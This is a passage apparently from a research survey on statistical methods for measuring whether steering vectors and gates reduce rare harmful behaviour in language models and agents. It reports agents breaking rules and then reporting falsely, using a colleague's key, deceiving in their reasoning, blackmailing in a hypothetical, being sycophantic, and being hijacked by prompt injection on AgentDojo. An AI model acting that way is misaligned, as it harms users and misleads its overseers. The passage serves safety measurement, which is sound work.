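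### The effect at a decision and the effect over a whole run

A branch that ends after one turn can miss effects that appear later. Fayyazi and colleagues let their agents continue for six more turns after the gate acted once.

| Model | Violations in the first turn, without and with gated steering | Violations by the end, without and with | Prevented violations that happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
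| Gemma | 41% and 5.5% | 65.5% and 57.5% | 70% |
| gpt-oss | 68.5% and 51% | 81% and 64% | 16% |
| Muse | 17.5% and 9.5% | 40.5% and 34% | 65% |
| Qwen | 26.6% and 4.3% | 40.2% and 23.4% | 59% |

For Gemma, an effect of 35.5 points in the first turn shrank to eight points later in the run. In most cases the agent had only delayed the violation, because the text it had already written still led towards one. When the gate checked every action instead of one, Gemma's violation rate by the end of the run fell from 68% to 15%.

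Following each branch to its end solves that problem, but it doesn't capture effects the intervention would have had before the branch. The model produced the saved state without the intervention, so branching can't detect whether the intervention changes how often an agent reaches such a state.

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to deploy an update but has no key. It can ask for one or search the shared folders, where it can find a colleague's key. Without an intervention, it finds the colleague's key in 10% of runs and uses it in 40% of those. The table compares two interventions that act throughout the run.

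| | Finds the key | Uses it once found | Uses it, over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Intervention A | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Intervention B | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Researchers who save the state just after the agent finds the key will measure no effect for A, because from that point the agent uses the key 40% of the time with or without A. Over whole runs, however, A prevents four fifths of the harm. They will also conclude that B halves the harm, although it has no effect over whole runs.

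If r is the probability of reaching the state and h the probability of harm once there, with r′ and h′ for the intervention, the change over the whole run is

r′h′ − rh = r(h′ − h) + (r′ − r)h′.

Branching from a saved state measures h′ − h, which gives the first term but not the second. For A, the first term is zero and the second is −3.2 points. For B, the terms are −2 and +2 points, so they cancel.

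Researchers can estimate the missing term by running the early part of the task in both conditions and counting how often the agent reaches the risky state. This takes fewer runs than measuring harm directly, because the risky state is more common than harm. Detecting the fall from 10% to 2% in how often the agent finds the key needs about 135 runs per condition, and each run can stop once the agent finds it. Detecting the fall in harm from 4% to 0.8% needs about 355 complete runs per condition. Researchers should also save states from the runs with the intervention, because a steered agent may have written different things before finding the key, which could change what it does next.

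A vector's effect can depend heavily on which saved states researchers test it at. Fayyazi and colleagues built a second vector to make Muse's final reports honest, using 876 reports sampled at 87 saved states. They tested it at states where the agent had broken a rule and only then asked for permission. Steering reduced false reports from 71% to 44%, while a random direction of equal size left them at 69%. At states from other runs where the agent had broken a rule but rarely asked for permission afterwards, the same vector did not help, and false reports went from 48% to 60%.

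Saving the state earlier captures more of the intervention's effect, but harm becomes rarer and the continuations longer. *The Point of No Return* (2026) searches for where a decision forms in a model's written reasoning. It starts with reasoning that ended in deception, samples continuations from different sentences, and uses binary search to look for the earliest sentence after which more than half of them are deceptive. It then samples more densely where the rate of deception changes most. In many cases the rate was nearly flat except for jumps at a few sentences. An intervention may have little effect if the state is saved after such a jump. Researchers who choose the branch point this way need new continuations to measure the effect there.

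Only complete runs in both conditions include every effect of the intervention. Fayyazi and colleagues also did complete runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide text in a tool's output to make the agent work for them. They recalibrated the gate on 29 tasks, kept the steering vector unchanged, and applied the gate to every action from the start of each run. Over 664 combinations of task and attack, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss. For gpt-oss, 90 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 18 only with it. The software did not reproduce runs exactly, so some of those 108 changes would have occurred without the intervention.

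## Log-probabilities of fixed text: scoring prepared answers with and without steering

Matching the two conditions on prompts, random numbers or starting states makes a count of harmful responses less noisy, but researchers still have to sample the responses. They can skip sampling when a single token determines the outcome, because the model computes that token's probability before sampling begins. If the harm rate on a prompt falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, calculating the token's probability once in each condition gives both rates exactly. Detecting the same change with separate random samples would take 94,000 responses.

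### When one token settles the outcome

The usual case is a multiple-choice question that the model must answer with one letter. Miller recommends using the correct letter's probability as the score whenever the model answers without reasoning first. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, this removes two thirds of the variance from grading one sampled answer per question. The remaining third comes from differences between questions, so sampling more answers per question can't reduce it.

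In a paired comparison, the only remaining variance is then Var(d), the variance of the true effect between prompts. If 1% of prompts have a harm rate of 10% and the intervention halves it, the number of prompts needed falls from 44,000 to roughly 780. Generating more responses per prompt cannot reduce the number below that.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured steering this way on four open models and seven behaviours, including refusal, resistance to being shut down, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. Each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. If z₊ and z₋ are the logits of the two answers, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, the measure is

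exp(z₊)/[exp(z₊) + exp(z₋)],

averaged over the questions.

Because scoring fixed text requires no sampling, Raj could test every layer of each model at two strengths, and then nine layers around the best one at nine strengths. Raj fixed the layer and strength before measuring the effect on new questions. The effects on the new questions had nearly the same order of size as the original ones (rank correlation 0.945), but they carried over unevenly to free-form responses.

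Raj's formula ignores every token except the two answers, which can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose the probabilities are 30% for the harmful answer, 60% for the harmless one, and 10% for anything else, such as a refusal to choose. Steering changes these to 3%, 3% and 94%. The harmful answer is now a tenth as likely, but its share of the two answers' combined probability has risen from 33% to 50%. Researchers can catch this by also reporting the combined probability.

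Token probabilities can also vary between runs. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), the probability of a score of three was 90% on one run of a query and 82% on another. The probabilities sometimes differed even when the responses were identical. Scoring the same text several times without steering shows how large this noise is.

Few harmful behaviours consist of a single token, so researchers may want to use a first-token probability, such as the probability that a long response begins with "Sorry", as a proxy for harm. The harm rate is the sum, over all possible first tokens, of each token's probability times the harm rate of responses that begin with it. Changing the first-token probabilities therefore changes the harm rate only if some openings lead to more harm than others.

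*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tests a similar link on school maths problems by forcing models to begin their answers with particular tokens. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B assigned a probability of 99.5% to its most likely first token and about 0.00003% to its twentieth most likely, but its answers were correct about equally often after either. For the base version, accuracy fell from 70% after the most likely token to 55% after the twentieth. The first token of a refusal is probably more informative than the first token of a maths answer, but confirming that for a given model requires sampling responses.

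### Prepared answers to open questions

To score longer texts, researchers give the model a prompt followed by an answer they wrote in advance. They then add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each computed from the prompt and the answer tokens before it. This takes one pass through the model with steering and one without.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, proposed testing steering with the log-probabilities of prepared answers because they distrusted both lettered answers and single generated responses. In one example, they steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, which means accepting changes people want to make to it. The steered model picked "Yes, I authorize this change" when asked about a change to its tone and given two options, but it declined when asked the same question without the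 options.

In another example, a single response hid the effect of steering. They steered the model towards myopia, a preference for short-term rewards, and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. The sampled response was to wait. But at the deciding token, the steered model gave "latter" and "immediate" probabilities of 39% each, and "shorter" and "short" a combined 16%. Without steering, none of the most probable tokens favoured the short term.

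For the main test, the researchers had GPT-4 write two continuations for each of 50 open-ended prompts, a positive one that matched the desired behaviour and a negative one that opposed it. They scored every continuation with and without steering, and rescaled the likelihoods in each condition by the average of the highest negative value and the lowest positive one. The metric compares the conditions on the texts where the unsteered model's preference for the behaviour was weakest, meaning the least likely positive texts and the most likely negative ones. The table gives the results for the weakest quarter.

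| Intervention | Rise for positive texts | Fall for negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, by changing selected attention heads | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Steering away from hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Steering towards corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Steering towards myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Steering towards hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Steering towards sycophancy | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Only the truthfulness intervention clearly moved both kinds of text in the intended direction. Steering towards myopia made both short-sighted and far-sighted answers less likely, so it would have looked like a success if Pres and colleagues had scored only the negative texts. They also tested the sycophancy vector on truthful and false statements, because earlier work had suggested that it might make the model less truthful, and found almost no effect.

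These results come from 50 prompts per behaviour and have no confidence intervals. The rescaling depends on only two texts, so a change in either one shifts every score in that condition. The choice of texts can also create an apparent effect. A disturbance that only flattened the differences between texts would raise the least likely positive ones and lower the most likely negative ones, which the metric counts as success. Pres and colleagues did not test a control vector, which could have shown whether this happened.

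### The same steering vector with the answer letters reassigned

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), Gao, Peng and colleagues asked whether a vector that changes a model's lettered answers affects its judgement or only its preference for a letter. They used NormBank, a dataset of everyday situations in which a behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on one detail. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

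They built their vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters while keeping each vector fixed. When A means expected, a vector built to favour "expected" should favour A if it represents that judgement, but still favour C if it represents the letter.

On average over four models, steering with the original letters raised the target answer's log-probability, relative to the alternative, by 4.63 more than random vectors of the same size did. Under the five other assignments of letters to meanings, the shift towards the target meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18 and averaged 0.29, while the shift towards the original letters stayed between 3.00 and 4.13. The average shift towards the target meaning would have been −0.93 if steering had affected only the letters, always by the same amount, and 4.63 if it had affected only the meaning. Most of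 the original effect was therefore a preference for particular letters. More questions in the original format would not have revealed this, because the letter and the meaning coincided in all of them.

The pattern has exceptions. In a larger test that also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with digits, the vectors for Llama, Mistral and Gemma mostly followed the letters, but Qwen's followed the meaning more. On a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the meaning under all five reassignments, though that test used different layers and strengths.

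The vectors came from activations at the last token before the answer, after the model had read the lettered options. Gao and colleagues also built vectors from the end of the scenario, before the question. Those vectors had a 98% smaller letter effect, but they also had little effect on meaning. Averaging the vectors from all six letter assignments worked better. It weakened the letter effect relative to the meaning effect in every model and increased the effect on answers written out as words from 2.85 to 3.91.

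### Likelihoods compared with what models write

Gao and colleagues also compared lettered answers with open responses, using published steering vectors for two sizes of Llama 2. Three language models scored the open responses from 0 to 10, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings of 180 responses. The table shows averages across the two Llama 2 models. Its columns use different scales and steering strengths, so only the signs are comparable.

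| Steering towards | Change in lettered answers (log-probability) | Change in open responses (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.60 |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.13 |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | +1.11 |

The 95% interval for refusal in open responses runs from −0.54 to 0.18, which includes zero, so the large effect on lettered answers was not detected in open responses. Greedy decoding may explain part of this difference, because it can hide changes in uncommon responses. But it cannot easily explain why sycophancy increased in open responses while decreasing slightly in lettered answers.

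Similar disagreements appear when researchers compare different models. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) studied models adapted to Nepali written in Latin letters. Among the small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B differed most in the probability they assigned to a set of reference texts, but the texts they generated matched the references about equally well. During scoring, a model predicts each token from the reference's earlier tokens, whereas during generation it continues from its own. It can therefore assign a text high probability without ever producing it.

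Likelihood scores tend to be steadier. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, tested whether telling Llama 3.1 8B that it was, for example, female or Hispanic changed its accuracy on knowledge questions. The scores' standard deviation averaged 0.020 when the model generated its answers and 0.013 when the researchers took the most likely of the four options, so the second method had less than half the variance.

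Taking only the most likely option discards information. According to *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which examines tests of whether models use the right pronouns for people, the minimum rate at which probability-based and generated verdicts disagree depends on how probable the top token is. If a model prefers "they" to "she" by 60% to 40%, a verdict based on the preferred pronoun will not match about 40% of its sampled responses. Steering could likewise raise the probability of one of two answers from 10% to 40% without changing which one the model prefers.

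### How a fixed-text score can misstate the change in harm

A prepared text is one of many harmful texts a model could write. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, scored a single harmful sentence for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A sentence with the same ingredients in a different order would be just as harmful, but the score would not count it. To cover other wordings, they sampled at least 100 responses to each request and searched them for a keyword. Log-probabilities can't replace that search efficiently, because the keyword can appear anywhere in a response.

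For example, suppose a model's harm rate is 0.1% and one casually worded answer accounts for a tenth of it. A steering vector makes the model more formal, so the probability of this answer falls from 0.01% to 0.001%, while the total probability of all other harmful answers rises from 0.09% to 0.099%. The score shows a tenfold fall in the answer's probability, but the harm rate is still 0.1%.

Such errors grow with the length of the text. If steering lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01, each token becomes about 1% less probable, but a 300-token text becomes about 20 times less probable. Dividing the total change in log-probability by the number of tokens gives a smaller figure, which no longer describes how often the model would write the text.

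Holding the model's reasoning fixed hides any effect that steering has through the reasoning. Suppose an agent's reasoning becomes desperate in 10% of runs, and the agent then blackmails someone half the time, so its blackmail rate is 5%. Steering makes desperate reasoning four times as common, which raises the blackmail rate to 20%. If researchers insert the same desperate reasoning in both conditions and score the decision that follows, they will find a 50% probability of blackmail with and without steering. Branching an agent run from a saved state has the same limitation. Scoring the reasoning along with the decision would show the change, but only for that one piece of reasoning.

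Ordinary log-probabilities describe sampling at temperature 1 from the whole vocabulary, but many applications use a lower temperature or a top-p cut-off. A top-p cut-off of 90% keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90%, and discards the rest. If steering raises the probability of a harmful token from 1% to 2%, and a single harmless token has the remaining probability, this cut-off discards the harmful token both with and without steering.

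| Sampling settings | Harmful token without steering | Harmful token with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 90% | 0% | 0% |

The same intervention doubles the harm, quadruples it or has no effect, depending on the sampler's settings. Researchers can avoid a mismatch between the raw probabilities and those the sampler uses by applying its settings to the probabilities before using them. For a long text they have to do this at every token, and if the sampler discards even one of the text's tokens, the model could never write that text.

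Averaging log-ratios across prompts can give the wrong sign. A log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability with steering to the probability without it. In the example below, the probabilities are exact harm rates, so any error comes from the averaging.

| Prompt | Harm rate without steering | Harm rate with steering | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | −0.69 |
| B | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | +4.61 |
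| Average | 5.0% | 2.5% | +1.96 |

The average log-ratio corresponds to a sevenfold increase in harm, but the average harm rate has halved. Prompt B dominates that average log-ratio, although it contributes almost no harm in either condition. The logit difference in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) is also the logarithm of a ratio, so its average has the same weakness. The study also reports the share of prompts that steering moves in the wrong direction. Extreme ratios can't distort that share, but it would still give prompt B as much weight as prompt A.

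If each probability is a harm rate, the solution is to average the probabilities before comparing the conditions. This does not work well for long prepared texts, because their probabilities differ so much that the average depends almost entirely on the few most probable texts.

### Using the score alongside sampled responses

Researchers can still use a biased score to adjust an estimate based on sampled responses. Statisticians call a quantity used this way a control variate. The method needs one set of prompts with both sampled responses and scores, and a larger set from the same population with scores only. If the first set has a lower average score than the larger one, it probably contains prompts with less harm than usual, and the researchers correct the estimate for that.

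Prediction-powered inference, which researchers developed to combine a small number of reliable labels with many cheap predictions, uses the same idea. Its estimate, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives it, is

average of (Y − λX) over the first set + λ × average of X over the larger set.

In a steering experiment, Y would be the difference in sampled outcomes on a prompt with and without steering, X the difference in scores, and λ the weight given to the score. Suppose that on 200 prompts the sampled harm rate falls by 4 points and the score falls by 3, while on 2,000 further prompts the score falls by 5. With λ = 0.5, the estimated effect is (−4 + 1.5) − 2.5 = −5 points, rather than −4, because the 200 prompts seem to have responded less to steering than is typical.

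If the score exaggerates every effect, it does so in both sets, and the error cancels on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any weight that researchers fix in advance, however poor the score. The weight only affects the variance. With the best weight, a score that has a correlation of ρ with the sampled outcomes removes a share of the variance equal to

ρ² × U/(U + n),

where n is the number of prompts with sampled responses and U the number with scores only. If U is much larger than n, a correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%.

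*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which applies the method to language models and agents, expresses the gain as an effective sample size. A correlation of 0.5 multiplies the effective sample size by 1.33, and a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by 5.3. With large samples, using the score with the best weight is never worse than ignoring it. With small samples, the weight is uncertain, and inaccurate predictions can make the results worse (*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, 2026).

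*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists estimating differences between competing models as one use of the method. Human judgement of the responses is usually the expensive step in these evaluations, and a language model supplies the predictions. This works well when the behaviour is common. Suppose an automated judge detects 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 20% of responses are harmful, using its verdicts can remove 83% of the variance. If 0.1% are harmful, the same judge can remove only 7%, because it wrongly flags 11 harmless responses for every harmful one it detects.

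A score computed from the prompt or from a prepared text faces a stricter limit, because it contains no information about which response the sampler will draw. Even a perfect score, equal to the true effect on each prompt, can only remove the variance that comes from differences between prompts. With one response per prompt in each condition, its squared correlation with the sampled difference is

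ρ² = Var(d)/{Var(d) + E[p(1−p) + q(1−q)]},

where p and q are a prompt's harm rates without and with the intervention. If 1% of prompts have a harm rate of 10% and the intervention halves it, ρ² is only 1.8%. The perfect score would reduce the number of prompts needed from 44,000 to about 43,000.

If researchers knew the score was perfect, they could use it directly and would need only the roughly 780 prompts calculated earlier. But they can't know this without sampling, and relying on sampled outcomes to guard against bias brings back the noise in those outcomes.

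More responses per prompt make the score more useful, because they reduce the sampling variance that the score can't predict. In the same example, a perfect score could remove 15% of the variance with ten responses per prompt in each condition, and 64% with a hundred. The total would still be about 43,000 responses per condition, however the researchers divided them among prompts.

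## Log-probabilities as weights: estimating rare harm from a steered model's samples

The log-probability of a prepared harmful text measures how likely a model is to write that text, but not how likely it is to write other harmful texts. Importance sampling avoids this problem by sampling responses from a model that often produces harmful ones. Researchers then use log-probabilities to work out how much each harmful response should count towards the harm rate of the model they want to measure.

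### How the weights work

Suppose a model can give only two answers, "Sure", which is harmful, and "Sorry", which is not. It says "Sure" 0.1% of the time, while a copy steered towards harm says it 50% of the time. If researchers draw 100 responses from the steered copy, they will get about 50 harmful ones. The original model is 500 times less likely to say "Sure" than the copy, so each of these responses counts as 0.002 of a harmful response. The estimated harm rate is 50 × 0.002/100, or 0.1%, which matches the original model's true rate.

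The number 0.002 is an importance weight. The weight of a text x is p(x)/s(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model writes x and s(x) is the probability that the sampled model does. The estimated harm rate is the sum of the weights of the harmful responses, divided by the total number of responses. This estimate is correct on average because the weight cancels the factor by which the sampled model makes each text more or less likely, provided that the sampled model can write every harmful text that the original can.

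In this example, 100 weighted responses give a standard error of about a tenth of the harm rate. Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that the number of responses plain sampling needs for the same precision is about 100 divided by the rate, which is 100,000 here.

If there were only two possible answers, researchers could read the 0.1% from the model's output. They cannot do this for long responses, because nobody can list all the harmful ones. But once a model has written a response, they can calculate that response's probability under any model whose token probabilities they can compute.

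The ideal model to sample from would write only harmful texts, in the same proportions as the original model's harmful texts. Every weight would then equal the harm rate, so one response would be enough to estimate it. Building such a model would require already knowing the harm rate, so researchers look for an approximation.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to a related problem in which the randomness comes from the input. They estimated how often three small models, given random strings of tokens, would have a target token as their top choice. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They used gradients, which show how changing an input token affects the output, to sample inputs likely to produce the target token. This worked better than fitting a curve to the model's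 internal activations and extrapolating to the rare outcome. They note that importance sampling will probably fail if it cannot find any input that produces the rare output.

### Weighted samples checked against plain ones

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a fixed request when its tokens are sampled at random. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that safety-trained models should refuse. For each model, they made a version steered towards harm but limited how far it departed from the original. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings expected to give the least variable estimates, then applied those settings to every request.

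For each request, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 responses from the steered model, weighted those the judge scored at 0.75 or more, and compared the result with their 10,000 plain samples of the original model. Most of the estimates agreed closely. They estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and say that 500 weighted samples can estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

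The plain samples are a weak check on the rarest harm. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 samples contains one harmful response on average, and none in 37% of cases. Even ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the plain samples contained no harm, so a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 was included only if its plain estimate was at least ten times too high. The comparison supports the method for rates of about 0.1% and above, but provides little evidence of its accuracy for much rarer harm.

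Some of the individual estimates show this limit. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated harm rate of Microsoft's Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which no feasible number of plain samples could confirm. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request was exactly zero, which normally means only that none of the sampled responses was harmful. Across 25 rewordings of the request, Qwen's highest estimated rate was 14%.

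Angell and colleagues checked their ranking of rewordings with new plain samples. On a subset of 100 requests, they compared the original wording with the rewording that had the highest estimated harm rate. The table shows how often a set of 100 plain responses included at least one harmful response.

| Model | Original wording | Rewording with the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
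| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

The new samples matter because the highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high. The estimates clearly identified more dangerous wordings, but this test doesn't show whether the estimated rates were accurate.

The method also worked for two behaviours that can occur in response to harmless questions, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20 leading questions for each behaviour. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which does not exist. Another language model scored the responses, and a response counted only if it was coherent as well as sycophantic or made up. Angell and colleagues used estimates from 10,000 plain samples as the reference, and importance sampling came at least as close to it as plain sampling did at every sample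 size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination in both models.

A later attempt to use the method was less successful. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* reports results for Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT with 1,024 weighted samples per estimate, averaged over five runs.

| Type of request | Rate from 10,000 plain samples | Weighted estimate | Error | Harmful share of the steered samples |
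|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% | 2.34% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% | 1.88% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 0.39% |

The last column suggests that the steering was poorly tuned. For two of the three types, the steered model produced harmful responses less often than the original, so sampling from it had no advantage. These results are weak evidence against a well-tuned version, but they show that the savings depend on finding good settings for each model, which also takes samples.

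### Estimating the difference between two conditions

Angell and colleagues estimated the harm rate of one model, using steering only to find harmful responses. Measuring the effect of an internal intervention requires the difference between two harm rates. Researchers could estimate each rate separately, but to detect a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% with 80% power, each estimate's standard error must be no more than about 16% of the rate. Estimates within a factor of two of the truth would not be precise enough.

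Instead, they can draw half of the responses from each condition and score every response under both. Let p(x) be the probability of text x without the intervention, q(x) its probability with the intervention, and m(x) the average of the two. The estimated change in the harm rate is

(1/N) × Σ [q(x) − p(x)]/m(x),

where the sum covers the harmful responses from both conditions and N is the total number of responses, harmful or not. On average, a draw produces text x with probability m(x), so the text's expected contribution per draw is m(x) × [q(x) − p(x)]/m(x), or q(x) − p(x). Adding this up over all harmful texts gives the true difference in harm rates.

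For example, suppose the untouched model writes a harmful text with probability 0.02% and the intervention lowers this to 0.01%. The weighted design divides the change, −0.01%, by the average of the two probabilities, 0.015%, so each copy of the text contributes about −0.67, whichever model wrote it. In the plain design with separate samples, each copy would contribute −2 if it came from the untouched model and +2 if it came from the altered one. The factor is two because N counts both conditions, and each rate comes from only half of the responses. The untouched model is twice as likely to have written the text, so these contributions average about −0.67. The weighted design uses this average directly, which removes the noise caused by which model wrote the text.

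The saving depends on L, the natural logarithm of q(x)/p(x) for the whole text. In terms of L, a harmful response contributes

[q(x) − p(x)]/m(x) = 2 × tanh(L/2),

where tanh is a function that is close to L/2 when L is small and levels off at −1 and 1. When harm is rare, the variance of the estimate is approximately the average squared contribution divided by N. A harmful response contributes 4 to the sum of squares in the plain design and 4 × tanh²(L/2) in the weighted one. Both designs produce the same number of harmful responses on average, so the variance relative to separate samples is

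the average of tanh²(L/2) over the harmful responses.

| Size of L | Factor by which the text's probability changes | Variance relative to separate samples | Reduction in responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0025 | 400-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.06 | 17-fold |
| 0.69 | 2 | 0.11 | 9-fold |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.21 | 5-fold |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.58 | 1.7-fold |
| 5 | 148 | 0.97 | Almost none |

The table assumes that the size of L is the same for every harmful text. If the intervention exactly halves the probability of every harmful text, the running example needs about 5,200 responses per condition instead of 47,000, including about eight harmful responses in total. Perfectly coupled random numbers would require 15,700, three times as many, because coupling still counts each response only as harmful or harmless, while weighting measures how much the probability of each harmful text changed.

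Like matching on prompts or random numbers, weighting helps most when the intervention has a small effect. If the intervention eliminates harm, q(x) is zero for every harmful text and weighting gives no benefit. The formula also applies only when harm is rare. If nearly every response is harmful in both conditions, plain counting can be more precise.

### Multiple importance sampling

Statisticians call the use of samples from several sources multiple importance sampling. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) credits it to Hesterberg, to Veach and Guibas, and to Owen and Zhou. The usual weighting rule, the balance heuristic, weights every draw as if it had come from a single mixture of the sources, which here is m(x). Veach and Guibas developed the rule for computer graphics.

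Researchers can fix the number of responses from each condition without biasing the result. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) explains that this is equivalent to stratified sampling from the mixture, in which each source supplies a set share of the draws. Researchers could also weight each response using only the model that wrote it, which avoids scoring it under the other model, but Owen points out that this gives a higher variance.

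Researchers can apply the same rule after adding a third model, steered towards harm, and drawing a third of the responses from each model. Each harmful text then contributes [q(x) − p(x)] divided by the average of its probabilities under the three models. Suppose the third model is harmful 10% of the time and writes the harmful texts in the same proportions as the untouched model. If the intervention halves the probability of each of those texts, the running example needs only about 230 responses in total.

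That figure is a best case, since no real model will match those proportions. But a poor third model would worsen the estimate only to a limited extent. According to *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014), the variance with J sources is at most J times that of the best single source for the same total number of draws, and it can be much lower. Owen and Zhou proved that, with a suitable control variate, the combined estimate is at least as precise as one that uses only the best source's share of the draws, even if researchers don't know in advance which source is best.

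### Long responses and very large weights

L tends to grow with the length of the response, as the score of a prepared answer does. A consistent change of 0.01 per token gives an L of 3 after 300 tokens, and when L is 3, weighting reduces the number of responses needed by only about a fifth. Changes in random directions partly cancel, but if they are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, L still has a standard deviation of about 1.7 after 300 tokens and 3.2 after 1,000.

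The next table shows how this spread affects the running example. It assumes that the intervention halves the overall harm rate and that L is normally distributed among the untouched model's harmful responses. The last column applies when researchers sample only from the untouched model and use weights to estimate the harm rate with the intervention. Separate samples without weighting would take 94,000 responses.

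| Standard deviation of L | Total responses, half from each condition | Total responses, all from the untouched model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,500 | 7,900 |
| 0.5 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 26,000 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 55,000 | 430,000 |
| 3 | 77,000 | 64 million |

When L varies little, sampling only the untouched model is slightly more efficient, because it produces more harmful responses. When L varies a lot, a few harmful texts become hundreds of times more probable with the intervention, and each one the untouched model generates receives a weight in the hundreds. The estimate then depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes such a text. Sampling from both conditions prevents this, because each response can contribute only between −2 and 2. At worst, the estimate is about as precise as one from separate samples.

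Weighting can still work when coupling fails, because many small changes can make two texts almost certain to differ somewhere while barely changing the probability of any one text. Suppose the model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 300 positions, and the intervention shifts each choice to 51% and 49%. With this 1% change per token, shared random numbers help very little. Each token's log-probability changes by about 0.02. If the directions of these changes are random, they add a standard deviation of only 0.35 to L. If the intervention still halves the overall rate of harm, weighting would need about 6,300 responses per condition.

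Researchers can also keep L small by leaving out tokens that the rule for deciding harm does not use. If the rule uses only the first 50 tokens of a response, the weights need to include only those tokens, and the estimate remains unbiased. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, this reduces the spread of L from 1.7 to 0.7.

For models that reason before answering, Angell and colleagues give a formula that includes the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer. For conversations, the weights multiply across turns. Both cases make L larger, and they did not test either one.

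Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of samples required when sampling from a different model is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average log-ratio between the two distributions. For a rare event, the relevant divergence is between the distribution of the original model's harmful responses and the distribution of all the sampled model's responses.

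If the original model has a harm rate of 0.1%, plain sampling takes on the order of 1,000 responses by this measure. Sampling from a steered model that is harmful half the time, and matches the original's mix of harmful texts perfectly, takes about two. But if the steered model's harmful texts diverge from the original's by an average of 0.02 nats per token, the divergence over 300 tokens is 6 nats. That multiplies the number of responses by e⁶, or about 400, bringing it to about 800, nearly as many as plain sampling.

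Owen's slides include an example of a few weights dominating an estimate. The task was to estimate the probability that a ten-step software project with random step times would take more than 70 days. Making every step four times as long produced many late projects, but one of the 10,000 simulated projects had 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four steps that determined the project's finish in the original plan worked much better. With 200,000 simulations, the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling. For language models, this suggests that the sampled model should differ from the original only in ways that make harm more likely.

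### Harm that the sampled model does not write

Importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise but misses much of the harm. Suppose the original model's harm rate is 0.1%, split evenly between direct answers and short stories, and a steered model gives harmful direct answers 50% of the time but writes a harmful story only once in 100,000 responses.

In 1,000 responses from the steered model, researchers will see about 500 harmful direct answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and probably no harmful stories. The estimated harm rate will then be about 0.05%, half the true rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.047% to 0.053%. In about one experiment in 100, a single harmful story will appear with a weight of 50, and the estimate will jump to about 5%. The estimate is correct on average over many experiments because these rare overestimates offset the underestimates in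 nearly all the others.

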